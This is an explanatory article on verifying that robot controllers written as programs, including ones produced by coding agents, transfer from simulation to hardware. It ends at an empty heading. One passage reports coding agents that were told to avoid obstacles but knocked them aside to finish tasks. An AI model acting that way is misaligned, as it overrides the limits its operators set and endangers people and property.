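# Checking that a program-based controller behaves on hardware as it did in simulation

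## Program-based controllers and the gap between simulation and hardware

A controller is the part of a robot or vehicle that takes readings from cameras, joint encoders or distance sensors many times a second and uses them to send commands to the motors. Many recent controllers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that people can't read as instructions. A program-based controller is ordinary code, with conditions, thresholds and named steps. Engineers have written such code by hand for decades. More recently, automatic procedures have begun to generate it, testing drafts mainly in simulation, where a crash does no damage and the robot can be reset on command. Before engineers trust the finished program to drive a physical machine, they need some reason to expect the same behaviour there. They can get it from trials on the machine and, to differing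 degrees, from experiments with deliberately faulty simulators, reading the code, mathematical proof, and monitors that run alongside the program.

In mathematical terms such a program is a map from observations and internal state to actions. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the whole history of past observations and actions and maps that to the next action. Internal state is then whatever the program retains of the history, such as a running total or a count of failed grasps. One program in Verma's dissertation sets the throttle of a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. With the variable names spelled out, it comes to four lines:

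```
if -0.011 < track_position < 0.011:
    throttle = pid(engine_speed, target=0.45, P=3.54, I=0.03, D=53.39)
else:
    throttle = pid(engine_speed, target=0.39, P=3.54, I=0.03, D=53.39)
```

The function `pid` is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard formula in industrial control. It adds three terms, based on the current distance from the target, the accumulated past distance and the latest change in distance. The code sets a higher target engine speed when the car is near the centre line and a lower one elsewhere. The program uses two of the simulator's 29 sensors.

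### Where the programs come from

A synthesized program is one written by an automatic procedure, such as a search over programs in a small language. Verma's language has arithmetic, conditions and a few operations on sequences of readings. The designer also writes a sketch, a template that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves blanks. For the racing car, the sketch prescribes a choice among PID controllers and leaves open the gains and the condition for switching. The search fills in the blanks to maximise reward in the simulator. This is hard because the space of programs is vast and a small edit can change behaviour abruptly, which rules out the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

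Distillation avoids the difficulty by first training a neural network to do the task by trial and error. A synthesizer then searches for a program whose actions match the network's. Verma's first algorithm combines both ideas, using the network to guide the search. Verma concedes that the program can perform much worse than the network, so a later algorithm in the dissertation alternates between improving a blend of the two and searching for a program close to the improved blend.

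Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise software with tools, are the newest way to produce program-based controllers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this approach. In 2022, language models chose robot skills one at a time from a fixed menu. The system Code as Policies then had a model write Python that called perception and control functions. In 2026, general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex began to run and repair robot programs themselves.

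*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. The agent runs its program on 20 practice layouts, each a starting arrangement of the objects. It reads a status report and images for every step, finds the earliest step that went wrong and edits the code. The system keeps the edit only if the new version succeeds more often on 20 other layouts. In a task that required putting an apple in a bowl, one edit replaced a single arm movement to a set height with a loop that tried successively lower heights. With the full step-by-step reports, the agent reached 100% success on one task and 98% on another within five rounds. When it was told only whether the whole run had succeeded, it reached 12% and 0% on the same tasks after eight rounds. At the end the program is frozen, meaning that its code no longer changes and it calls no language model while it runs.

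All these procedures keep whatever scores well in the simulator, which can include programs that do so because of a flaw in it. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn of controllers that excel in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases. An engineer who writes a controller by hand may also misjudge the physics, but does not test hundreds of variants against the same misjudgement.

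### Why readable code looked easier to check

Verma's argument for programs starts with three problems with neural networks. They are hard for people to audit and debug, they are too large for automated reasoning tools, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce one useful controller and one useless one. A short program in a high-level language largely avoids the first two problems, because a person can follow it line by line and established program verification tools can take it as input. The language also limits which controllers the search can find, and Verma expected this to make learning more reliable.

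With coding agents, the argument has shifted towards testing and repair. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) value code because a machine can execute it, its intermediate steps leave a record, and it persists and can be revised. When a grasp fails, someone can use the record to find the routine involved and change it. But Fu and colleagues also note that raw perception, physical state and human intent are not code, a limit that matters more on a robot than on a web server. Someone reading the throttle program above can tell exactly what it computes from an engine speed of 0.40, but not whether the sensor reports 0.40 when the engine is running at a different speed.

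### The closed loop and where its two versions differ

A controller sends a command to the actuators, the actuators move the machine, the sensors measure the result, and the measurement affects the next command. Engineers call this circuit a closed loop, and they call the physical system under control, including the actuators and surroundings, the plant. A simulator replaces everything in the loop except the program. Because each command depends on the result of the last, a mismatch between the simulated and physical parts also affects later commands. Sometimes feedback corrects the error, as when a program that steers by the measured distance to an object compensates for a slightly wrong motor model. In other cases feedback amplifies the error, as when a delayed reading prompts an overcorrection and a second delayed reading makes it worse.

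The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the physical system, though usage varies. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies the term to any discrepancy between a simulated thing and its real counterpart, and notes that one experiment can mix simulated and real elements, as when a real car drives among virtual traffic. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap" between the simulated and real environments from the "performance gap" of a particular controller, which equals |J_sim − J_real|, the absolute difference between its expected reward in simulation and on hardware. The distinction is useful because a robust controller can have a small performance gap even in a crude simulator. However, a performance gap of zero doesn't show that the controller behaves the same way in both settings,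 because a program could reach the same average reward in each while failing on different layouts.

The most obvious source of the gap is dynamics, the way the machine moves in response to forces. Simulators usually treat robot links as perfectly rigid and joints as ideal, whereas real links bend and real gears have play. A battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque. Parts wear and motors heat up. Even where the equations are right, the masses and friction coefficients in them are hard to measure and drift over time.

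Simulators typically reduce contact to a few points and a simple friction law, whereas real surfaces deform, stick and slip. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, gives an invented but plausible example in which robots in office kitchens grasp a drawer handle correctly, but the pull stalls. The same pull opens the drawer easily in the rebuilt simulation, which lacks the real drawer's soft-close damper and catch.

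Sensors introduce errors too. Simulators often add random noise of constant size to each reading, whereas a real depth camera's errors depend on distance and surface and persist from one frame to the next. There are also quantities that no sensor reports. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a large collection of simulated robot tasks. Li and colleagues report that on 391 of the harder tasks, the strongest agent succeeded 28% of the time from sensor readings alone and 45% when it could also query the exact state of every object. A program tested with exact object positions has therefore passed an easier test than one that had to rely on sensor readings.

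Timing is easy to overlook because a simulator can wait for the program to finish. On hardware, messages arrive late or go missing, and the control loop may run at a different rate. The resulting problems can be hard to spot even in readable code like the racing program. In Verma's language, the derivative term is the difference between the last two readings, regardless of the time between them. Halving the loop rate doubles this difference for a steadily changing signal, so the gain of 53.39 acts like one of about 107, even though the code is unchanged. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing time, scheduling and latency as a separate class of causes from physics and sensing, and recommends that researchers publish loop rates and latency distributions. In the *Embodied First Exam*, the strongest agent solved 23 of 54 tasks when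 the simulated world paused between its commands and 17 when the world kept running. Part of that loss is due to the agent's thinking time, which a frozen program does not need.

Differences in number format cause smaller errors. A motor driver accepts only a finite set of power levels, so it rounds each command, and commands near zero may produce no movement. Sensors also round their readings. If engineers move the code from a workstation to a small onboard processor that uses shorter numbers, a reading very close to a threshold can round to the other side.

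Most programs send commands to lower-level controllers that someone else wrote. A robot arm accepts a target position, and the manufacturer's firmware determines how the arm reaches it, using filters, rate limits and current caps that the vendor rarely discloses and that general-purpose simulators leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues also point to safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls that exist only on the real machine. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the whole-body controller shifted the robot's base whenever its arms moved. The programs of Sun and colleagues had been developed with the lower body fixed and did not compensate for this movement. They succeeded in 13 of 40 real trials, compared with 84% in simulation on the same tasks.

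Finally, a simulator presents only the situations that someone thought to generate. Sun and colleagues moved each object by at most 3 to 6 cm along each table axis from its demonstrated position, and discarded layouts in which objects collided or lay out of reach. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a robot in a kitchen may encounter such layouts. Wider variation only partly solves this because, as *Physical AI* observes, a parameter range that includes the true value helps little if the simulator rarely samples near it.

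### A cart that brakes for a wall

A very small controller shows how one of these mismatches defeats correct code. A cart drives straight towards a wall. Once per control cycle of T seconds, its program either brakes or accelerates. The maximum acceleration is A, and the brakes deliver a deceleration of B. The program may choose to accelerate only if the distance left is at least

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv),

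where v is the current speed. The rule comes from Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, who proved it safe for robots that also drive curves. (They require strictly more than this distance, so that the robot never quite touches the obstacle.)

The formula follows from the worst case, in which the program has just chosen to accelerate. It cannot choose again for T seconds, during which the cart covers Tv + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v + AT)²/(2B). The formula is the sum of these two distances.

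If A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and the cart is moving at 2 m/s, it covers 0.205 m in one cycle of acceleration and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then needs 1.1025 m to stop. The rule therefore requires 1.3075 m of room, and a cart with exactly that much stops at the wall.

If the real brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², because the pads have worn or the floor is damp, the program still permits acceleration at 1.3075 m. From 2.1 m/s the cart now needs 1.47 m to brake to a stop and 1.675 m in all, so it hits the wall at 1.05 m/s, half the speed at which it began to brake. The code has no bug. A reader will find the right formula in it, and it will pass in a simulator with B = 2 from every starting point.

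Even with good brakes, the cart can hit the wall if the control cycle is too long. With B = 2 but a true cycle of 0.2 s, it needs 1.63 m to stop and hits the wall at about 1.14 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a bound on control delay in their proof, and note that without it the controller might never run.

A pessimistic choice of B allows for weak brakes. Mitsch and colleagues suggest using the brakes' minimum specification or the deceleration that the current terrain allows. With B = 1.5, the same formula returns 1.675 m, about 37 cm more than before, and the cart stops in time. However, someone must still know that 1.5 is a lower bound, or run a monitor that detects when it is not.

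### What "verify" can mean

An engineer who reports having verified the cart's controller may mean only that the program computes the formula its author intended, with the brackets in the right place and the units consistent. The cart's program is correct in this sense, even though the cart hits the wall. Reading the code, unit tests and program-verification tools all help to check this kind of correctness, and it is here that readability helps most directly.

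A different claim is that the model matches the plant, meaning that the brakes deliver at least B and the cycle takes at most T. No analysis of the code can settle that, so someone has to measure the brakes. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a proof can show that the model contains no bugs but not that it is realistic.

The specification states precisely what the system must always or never do. The cart's specification forbids contact with a stationary wall but doesn't cover people. If a person may walk towards the cart at 1 m/s, and stopping takes up to 1.15 s, Mitsch and colleagues' version of the rule for moving obstacles requires another 1.15 m, almost double the original distance. Even this version guarantees only that the cart will be at rest in any collision. It allows the cart to stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it, so Mitsch and colleagues define a stricter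 property to rule that out.

Errors of this kind are common when a language model writes the specification. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of the results, 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% preserved the description's meaning. They also cite coding agents that were told to avoid obstacles but knocked them aside in most runs, treating completing the task as the only goal. A hardware trial tests the code and the model together against the real plant, but it would not necessarily expose such a fault, because someone still has to decide what counts as a success.

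## The same program run in simulation and on the robot

Running a program on the robot is the most direct way to find out how it behaves there, and it can expose a mismatch that nobody thought to simulate. Hardware trials are slow, though, because someone has to reset the scene each time and stand within reach of the stop button. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot. Several teams measured this in 2026, but they differed in what they counted as the same test.

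### One demonstration, four robots

Sun and colleagues' RESET system builds a simulator from a single successful demonstration on a real robot, recorded as colour images, depth maps, joint angles and gripper commands. It first works out where the camera was by aligning the arm's known geometry with the images. A coding agent then models each object as a 3D mesh, including the hollows and moving parts needed for stacking cups or pulling a drawer. The system scales the meshes to the depth measurements, fits the plane of the table and loads the scene into MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

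The success test also comes from the recording. RESET turns the final state into a list of geometric relations, such as the apple being inside the bowl, and also requires the objects to lie still after release. A person confirms the test once per task, and changed it for only one of the eight tasks. The agent cannot edit the test, and the program cannot read it.

Before practice begins, RESET replays the recorded joint commands in the rebuilt scene. Nothing attaches the objects to the gripper, so the simulated apple rises only if the fingers hold it. The system also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with their outlines in the camera images. Neither check is a good test of the simulated mass or friction, because changing those values barely affects either result. Sun and colleagues instead vary both randomly during practice.

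In simulation and on the robot, the program reads only camera images, calibration data, joint encoders and a few grasp offsets taken from the demonstration. It doesn't use the simulator's object positions, so the same code can run in both settings. Once practice ends, Sun and colleagues freeze the program and run it on 50 new simulated layouts per task. They then run it ten times per task on hardware, without editing it or helping the robot, after placing the objects by hand at varied positions.

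The demonstrations came from the xTrainer, a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The agent developed programs in simulation for each of three other robots, using the rebuilt scenes and success tests but no demonstrations. When Sun and colleagues ran the xTrainer programs unchanged on a simulated ARX LIFT2, which has different arms, the programs failed at all eight tasks.

| Robot | Tasks on hardware | Success in simulation | Success on hardware | 95% interval for hardware |
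|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 8 | 97% | 73/80 (91%) | 83–96% |
| Dual-arm Franka | 8 | 96% | 76/80 (95%) | 88–99% |
| ARX LIFT2 | 8 | 80% | 61/80 (76%) | 65–85% |
| Unitree G1 | 4 | 84% | 13/40 (33%) | 19–49% |

(The intervals, calculated here from the counts, give the range of underlying success rates that fit each result. The method is explained below.)

On the three robots with fixed bases, the success rate on hardware was within six percentage points of the rate in simulation. The differences on individual tasks were larger. LIFT2 opened the drawer in 9 of 10 real trials, compared with 70% in simulation, but lifted the box in 6 of 10, compared with 80%. With ten real trials per task, chance alone could easily produce either difference.

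The G1, a humanoid, did worse on hardware than in simulation on all four tasks, and chance cannot explain the results. The largest drop was in stacking cups, from 100% in simulation to 3 of 10 on the robot. The cause was the shifting base described earlier. The program locates the objects before each step, calculates where the hand should go, and then carries out the step without locating them again. If the base moves 2 cm during the reach, the hand can arrive 2 cm from the intended place. The base never shifted in the simulator, so practice there could not have corrected this error, and more simulated layouts would not have revealed it.

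### Comparing outcomes one by one

A program tested on ten layouts might fail on layouts 1 and 2 in simulation but on 9 and 10 on the robot. Its success rate would be 80% in both settings, so the performance gap would be zero. But the outcomes would match on only six layouts, and the program would have succeeded in simulation on both layouts where it failed on the robot. Paired trials, in which the same program starts from the same layout in both settings, would reveal these mismatches.

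Sun and colleagues ran paired trials on xTrainer and LIFT2. For each hardware trial, they recovered the objects' positions from the first camera frame, set up the same layout in the rebuilt scene and ran the frozen program there. The outcomes agreed in 76 of 80 trials (95%) on xTrainer and 72 of 80 (90%) on LIFT2.

LIFT2's lower figure is the stronger evidence. xTrainer succeeded in 73 of its 80 real trials, so always predicting success would have been right 91% of the time. The simulation was right in only three more trials. On LIFT2, always predicting success would have been right in 61 trials, or 76%, and the simulation was right in 11 more. LIFT2 also wasn't used to build or check the scenes, so its result is less likely to reflect a simulator tuned to one robot.

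The totals don't show whether each disagreement was a failure in simulation or on the robot, but they do give a minimum for how many trials failed in both. LIFT2 failed 19 real trials, and the simulated and real outcomes disagreed in 8. Even if all 8 were failures only on the robot, the program must also have failed in simulation in the other 11. On xTrainer, the minimum is 3 of 7 real failures.

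This suggests a practical use for the method, since the first camera frame is available before the arm moves. An operator could simulate the layout first and cancel the run if the simulated program fails. On LIFT2, this would have raised the success rate among the remaining trials from 76% to at least 88%. (In the least favourable case, the operator cancels 11 runs that would have failed, leaving 61 successes in 69.)

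This kind of agreement covers only the final result. Two runs that both fail count as a match even if the simulated gripper missed the cup and the real one knocked it over. A mismatch does not always indicate a fault in the simulator, because a real robot may succeed and then fail from what looks like the same layout. Measuring how often the robot's own results vary would require repeated runs from fixed layouts.

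Sun and colleagues report paired results for only two of the four robots, and the G1 is not one of them. If the G1's simulated programs had succeeded on the real layouts at their usual rate of 84%, simulation and hardware would have had different outcomes in at least half of the 40 pairs. The good agreement on two fixed-base arms is therefore little evidence about a robot whose base moves. That agreement also depends on the quality of the rebuilt scene, since making the simulated objects 10% to 20% larger often broke programs that had worked perfectly.

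### Totals, ratios and tasks

*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested a related system on the xTrainer robot but compared only totals. The researchers again rebuilt each scene from one demonstration, developed a program in simulation and froze it. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The size of this 12.5-percentage-point drop is quite uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about 1 to 24 points.

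The drop was nevertheless consistent across tasks. Six of the eight tasks had a perfect score in simulation, and on hardware the robot failed one or two of the ten trials for each. The score for moving a block from one arm to the other fell from 7 to 6, and the score for sweeping a block into a dustpan fell from 5 to 4. These two tasks had the lowest scores both in simulation and on hardware.

The ReSkill team traced each of the 18 real failures to the first step that went wrong. Six began in perception, when reflections or overlapping objects made the vision software miss an object or confuse it with another. Eight began during contact, mostly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped between the two arms. In the remaining four, sensor errors made the program move to the next step too early or too late. An engineer can learn what to repair from this breakdown, but not from the total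 of 62.

The totals don't show whether the simulation would have predicted these failures. If both sets of trials had used the same ten layouts for each task, the reported counts would be compatible with matching outcomes in anything from 70% to 87.5% of the trials. At 70%, the simulated program would have failed in only one of the 18 trials that failed on the robot, and at 87.5% in eight.

Some researchers report the real success rate divided by the simulated one as the share of performance retained after transfer, an interpretation that fails when programs do better on the robot than in simulation. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write robot programs, rewarding it when the programs worked in simulation, and then tested it on a Franka arm. It lifted a cube in 80% of 100 simulated trials and 84% of 25 real ones. For stacking one cube on another,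 the rates were 44% in simulation and 76% on the robot, a ratio of 173%.

The difference in stacking is too large to put down to chance. Programs written by human experts also stacked better on the robot (84%) than in simulation (73%), though they lifted almost equally well in both (92% and 93%). Perhaps the simulated contacts tolerated less error, or the real cubes started in easier positions. A simulator that underestimates success is less dangerous than one that overestimates it, but it can still lead a search to discard a program that would have worked. The CaP-X figures for the trained model also measure how well it writes programs, rather than how well one fixed program performs.

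*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with hardware using both a ratio and a form of pairing. Its system rebuilds a workspace in simulation from video and develops a program there in three stages. The program is first given exact object positions, then must rely on camera images, and finally must cope with random changes in object positions, camera calibration and movement. The system solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, across two robots, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on hardware.

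This comparison uses the same tasks in simulation and on the robot, so 80% is the share of simulated successes that carried over. But the layouts were not matched, and with only ten tasks the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The program was also not frozen in the sense used here. Its code stayed fixed during a run, but a coding agent watched the results and decided whether to continue, retry or switch to another step. Some of the transfer may therefore be due to the agent's decisions during the run.

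For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested the older Code as Policies system, which had success rates of 50.0% in simulation and 25.6% on hardware, a ratio of 51.1%. They state that this is not paired transfer, partly because the hardware scenes did not fully match the simulated tasks. Another program-writing system, Instruct2Act, solved 7 tasks in simulation and 5 on hardware, a ratio of 71.4%, but that ratio does not show whether the five were among the seven. Neither ratio is directly comparable with the 80% for Agentic RSR, because the three figures do not all measure the same thing.

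### How much a few trials can show

The smallest samples come from a second study on the Unitree G1. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software*, Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang (2026) had a coding agent develop programs for closing a drawer, closing a refrigerator door, and walking to a piece of furniture and stopping. For each task, the agent revised its code on ten simulated cases, and the researchers chose the version that succeeded most often on those same cases. The drawer and walking programs passed all ten. On the robot, the drawer program succeeded in 4 of 5 trials, the refrigerator program in 3 of 5, and the walking program in 4 of 5.

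These results are much better than RESET's on the same model of humanoid, and the design of the programs may be one reason. They receive new observations and issue new commands 50 times a second, so they can detect a shift in the robot's position during a movement. But pushing a door shut can also succeed despite errors that would make a grasp fail. The programs also ran on top of SONIC, a learned controller that turns their commands into whole-body motion, and Kuroki and colleagues did not separate its contribution from that of the code.

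They also adjusted some parameters for each task before the hardware trials, including the distances at which the robot should stop. Such changes are normal when setting up a robot, but they meant that the program run on hardware was not exactly the one that had passed in simulation, even if its logic was the same. In the braking example, a single wrong number turned a safe stop into a collision.

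Four successes in five trials is an observed rate of 80%, but many underlying rates could have produced it. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes rates that would make the result surprising. If the true rate were 28%, four or more successes in five would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.5%, four or fewer would be equally rare. The interval therefore runs from about 28% to 99.5%. For three successes in five, it runs from about 15% to 95%. Five trials can show that a program sometimes works, but they are too few to distinguish a mediocre program from an excellent one.

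A perfect score over a few trials does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If a program fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. In the RESET experiments, xTrainer and the Franka robot between them scored 10 out of 10 on a task eleven times. For ten trials, the approximate limit is 30% and the exact limit is 26%, so each of those scores is compatible with a program that fails one time in four.

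To show that a program fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 trials without a failure, which is more than the 280 that Sun and colleagues ran on all four robots. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, the time limit in the ReSkill tests, that is 1,000 hours of robot time, not counting resets. If an engineer changes the program after a failure, the count starts again because the earlier successes came from a different program.

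All these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Ten trials at one table, under the same lights and with fresh batteries, are weak evidence of how the robot will behave in a dim room or with a worn gripper, even if the interval is narrow. Paired trials can give an engineer something that extra hardware trials can't, which is some reason to trust the simulator on layouts that nobody has tried on the robot. They do this if simulated and real outcomes agree on difficult layouts as well as easy ones. That trust doesn't extend to effects the simulator leaves out.

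### Sixteen emergency stops

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that using recorded data in place of both a simulator and hardware trials can fail badly. The researchers wanted a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip, to steer towards an opening and pass through it. They had recordings of two related skills, steering towards a visual target in pig stomach tissue and advancing through a model colon. They proposed combining these by first aligning the endoscope with the opening and then moving it forward, and a coding agent turned this idea into a controller.

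The controller was a short rule on top of a neural network. The network, trained on the steering recordings, set how much to bend the tip. When its output called for little bending four times in a row, the rule treated the endoscope as aligned and issued a forward command of 16.7 motor units. The agent had checked that forward motion in the recordings mostly occurred when the tip was nearly straight. It also replayed recorded images through the controller and found that the rule triggered more often when the endoscope was well aligned.

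On the physical endoscope, which had to pass through a 10 mm hole in a silicone model, the controller completed none of its 16 attempts. Every attempt ended with a human operator pressing the emergency stop. The tip lunged forward each time, with a median delay of just 0.15 seconds, and Ng and colleagues ended the test early for safety. They give a 95% interval for the success rate of 0% to 19.4%. (They use the Wilson method, an approximation. The exact method gives an upper end of 20.6%.)

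The delay suggests that the rule failed by triggering too early. Commands went out 20 times a second, so four consecutive readings span 0.15 seconds. If the rule checked one prediction per command, it typically triggered almost as soon as it could, before the endoscope had started to align. Once it triggered, nothing in the controller responded to contact by stopping.

Replay could not reveal this, because recorded images do not change in response to the controller's commands. Replay shows what the controller would have commanded at each moment of someone else's run. If the controller moves the physical endoscope forward too soon, everything the camera sees afterwards changes, but in replay the next image stays the same. A simulator does change the images in response to commands, even if inaccurately. The endoscopy result is therefore evidence against relying on replay, not against simulation,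 which Ng and colleagues did not use for this test.

A diagnostic test gave another sign that offline scores could mislead. A method that ignored the camera and repeated the previous action in the recording matched the recorded actions more closely than the controllers that looked at the images. Human operators move an endoscope smoothly, so the last action is usually a good guess at the next. On a real endoscope there is no recorded operator to copy, so this method could not steer.

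### Why a success rate is not a safety rate

Ng and colleagues counted emergency stops separately from ordinary failures, and found that controllers with the same success rate sometimes needed different numbers of emergency stops. A neural network trained to imitate the recordings also failed all 21 attempts, but it never needed an emergency stop. Two other neural controllers each succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, but one needed five emergency stops and the other none.

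The success tests in the other studies mostly check final positions. RESET's test for the apple task requires the apple to come to rest in the bowl, but does not measure how hard the gripper pressed or what the arm touched on the way. A run can pass this test after a movement that would have injured someone standing nearby, while a robot that misses a cup and then waits for the time limit fails without putting anyone at risk. The list of causes for ReSkill's 18 failures is useful for repairs, but it groups the failures by where they began, not by whether they could have done harm.

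A safety rate needs its own definition of a dangerous event, such as contact above a certain force, and someone has to record every such event, including those in successful runs. Emergency stops are an imperfect measure because they depend on the operator's judgement and reactions, and because after a timely stop no one can see what would have happened next. Estimating the rate of rare events also takes many trials. The best controller in the endoscopy study, a neural network developed after the rule had failed, succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts on the silicone model with no emergency stops. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of emergency stops could still be as high as one in seven attempts.

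## What happens when the simulator or the success test is wrong

A simulated success rate depends on the program, the simulator that computes what each command does, and the success test that determines whether the result counts. An error in the simulator or the test can raise or lower the rate even when the program stays the same. In 2026 several teams measured how much such errors change the rate, mostly by deliberately introducing them or by scoring the same runs with two different tests.

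### Errors planted in a simulated world

Sun and colleagues altered the rebuilt scenes for six of their RESET tasks, one property at a time. They took programs developed in the unaltered scenes, ran them in the altered ones, and counted a program as broken if it succeeded in at most half of its runs. They also recorded whether RESET's two checks, replaying the demonstration and comparing object outlines, flagged each altered scene.

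| Change to the scene | Programs that broke | Scenes that the checks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Objects 10–20% smaller | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Objects 10–20% larger | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Table 2 cm lower | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Camera moved | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Friction cut to 0.3 times | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mass tripled | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Making the objects larger hurt performance far more than making them smaller, perhaps because a gripper opened wide enough for a small object may not fit around a large one. Moving the camera did not hurt performance, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the programs locating the objects again as they run. Both sides of the comparison were simulated, so the results show how sensitive the programs are to errors of a known size, but not how large the errors are in a typical rebuilt scene.

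The team then reversed the experiment. A coding agent developed programs in the altered scenes, and most did well when tested in the correct ones. A program for passing a mug between two arms and putting it in a box went from 0% to 100% success after the agent revised it in any of three altered scenes. The agent's edits tended to base movements on camera measurements, for example by setting the grasp height relative to the visible rim of an object instead of copying the height used in the demonstration. Such edits still work when the table is higher than expected.

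In cup stacking, by contrast, the simulator's error cancelled the program's. The agent's first program released the cups at the wrong height and succeeded in only 18% of runs in the correct scene. With the simulated table 2 cm too low, that height happened to be right, and the program passed 98% of its practice runs, so the agent had almost nothing to repair. In three independent repetitions, the finished program succeeded in 18%, 20% and 18% of runs in the correct scene, compared with 96% after practice in that scene. More practice with the low table would not have exposed the program's error.

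RESET's checks would have caught this case, because they flagged every lowered table. When the team replayed the apple demonstration in scenes with a low table or enlarged objects, the gripper came up holding nothing. Across all the geometric changes, the checks flagged 13 of the 16 scenes that broke a program and missed three with enlarged objects. They also flagged 21 altered scenes in which the program still worked, so a flag indicates wrong geometry but not whether the error matters for a particular program. The checks compare versions of one scene and flag those that reproduce the demonstration clearly worse than the best version, so they could miss an error that all the versions share.

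As expected, the checks never flagged tripled mass or reduced friction. When the agent practised in four scenes with different masses and friction, the mug program's success rate with a mug of triple mass rose from 10% to 100%. The same practice did not help with a drawer of triple mass, where the success rate stayed at 0%. Sun and colleagues explain that such a drawer requires a different way of making contact, which the agent did not find by practising with varied parameters.

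### Correcting the simulator from the robot

Random variation makes the program cope with a range of values without determining the true ones. Engineers can instead measure the machine and adjust the simulator to match, which is called system identification. Ruan, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this in *PyRUA-Dex* for a platform with two robot arms and two hands of 22 joints each. Coding agents wrote their programs, which were frozen before use and play the piano, stack cubes and write with a brush.

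The programs detect contact partly from how far a finger lags behind its commanded position, because an object in the way holds the finger back. If simulated fingers lag more or less than real ones in free air, a program that works in simulation may detect false contacts or miss real ones on hardware.

On the robot, the torque at each joint is

τ = K_p(q_ref − q) + K_d(q̇_ref − q̇),

where q is the joint's angle, q_ref is its target and the dots denote speeds. The stiffness K_p pulls the joint towards its target, and the damping K_d reduces the difference in speed. Ruan and colleagues copied these two gains from the robot's controller into the simulator and read the joint limits from the real hand. (The manufacturer's model gave one little-finger joint a range of 15 degrees, while the real joint has 25.) That left dry friction and the inertia of the motor's rotor. To find them, the team recorded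 each joint moving at 10, 50 and 150 degrees per second, replayed the same commands in simulation, and searched for the two values that minimised the mean squared difference between the simulated and measured angles.

The manufacturer's model had been off by 0.80 to 3.1 degrees, with the largest errors in fast grasps. On motions not used for fitting, the fitted model was off by 0.12 to 0.18 degrees. The real hand misses its targets by 0.11 to 0.22 degrees, so the model had little room to improve.

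This is good evidence about how the fingers move, but weaker evidence about what happens when they touch something. Ruan and colleagues did not fit contact stiffness or calibrate the simulated fingertip forces against the real sensors. They randomly varied other uncertain quantities, including finger-pad friction and object mass. Such a fit also sets no formal bound on the error for unrecorded motions.

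After each round of development, the team ran the programs on the robot and updated the simulation with what they learned, including the measured table height and softer contacts. Before one such update, a program that played "Ode to Joy" succeeded on all 32 layouts; afterward, it succeeded on none. The update had not changed the program's code, so the perfect score had depended on details of the simulation that the team later judged to be wrong. After another round of revision, the program succeeded on 31 layouts, a score that depends on the new details in the same way. Repeated trials at the real piano could show whether this score better predicts performance there, but Ruan and colleagues measure reliability in simulation and show the programs running on the robot without reporting success rates.

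A few runs of the whole task can also help correct a simulator. In Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues' *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent builds a toolbox of robot functions in simulation and then gets five physical trials per task, about ten minutes of robot time. After each trial, the system replays the same program in the simulator. The agent compares the two recordings and edits the simulator until the replay reproduces the behaviour that mattered, such as a missed grasp. It then writes several fixes to the program, tries them all in the corrected simulator and chooses what to run in the next physical trial.

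With the finished toolboxes, the robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The best of four other methods succeeded in 3. To test how much the simulator helped, Hu and colleagues replaced the robot with a second, independently built simulator. On seven barcode tasks, the full method succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 58% when the agent had the same five trials but couldn't test its repairs in simulation. A language model wrote a new program for every run, so these figures measure the toolbox rather than any single program.

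A failure is easy to misdiagnose from five trials. If a plate slips, its surface may be smoother than the simulator assumed, or the gripper may have closed off-centre, and changing either in the simulator could make the replayed plate slip too. The agent judges for itself when the match is good enough. Ruan and colleagues had separate test motions to detect a bad fit, but in SimEX a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed until the next physical trial fails.

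### Success tests that pass failures

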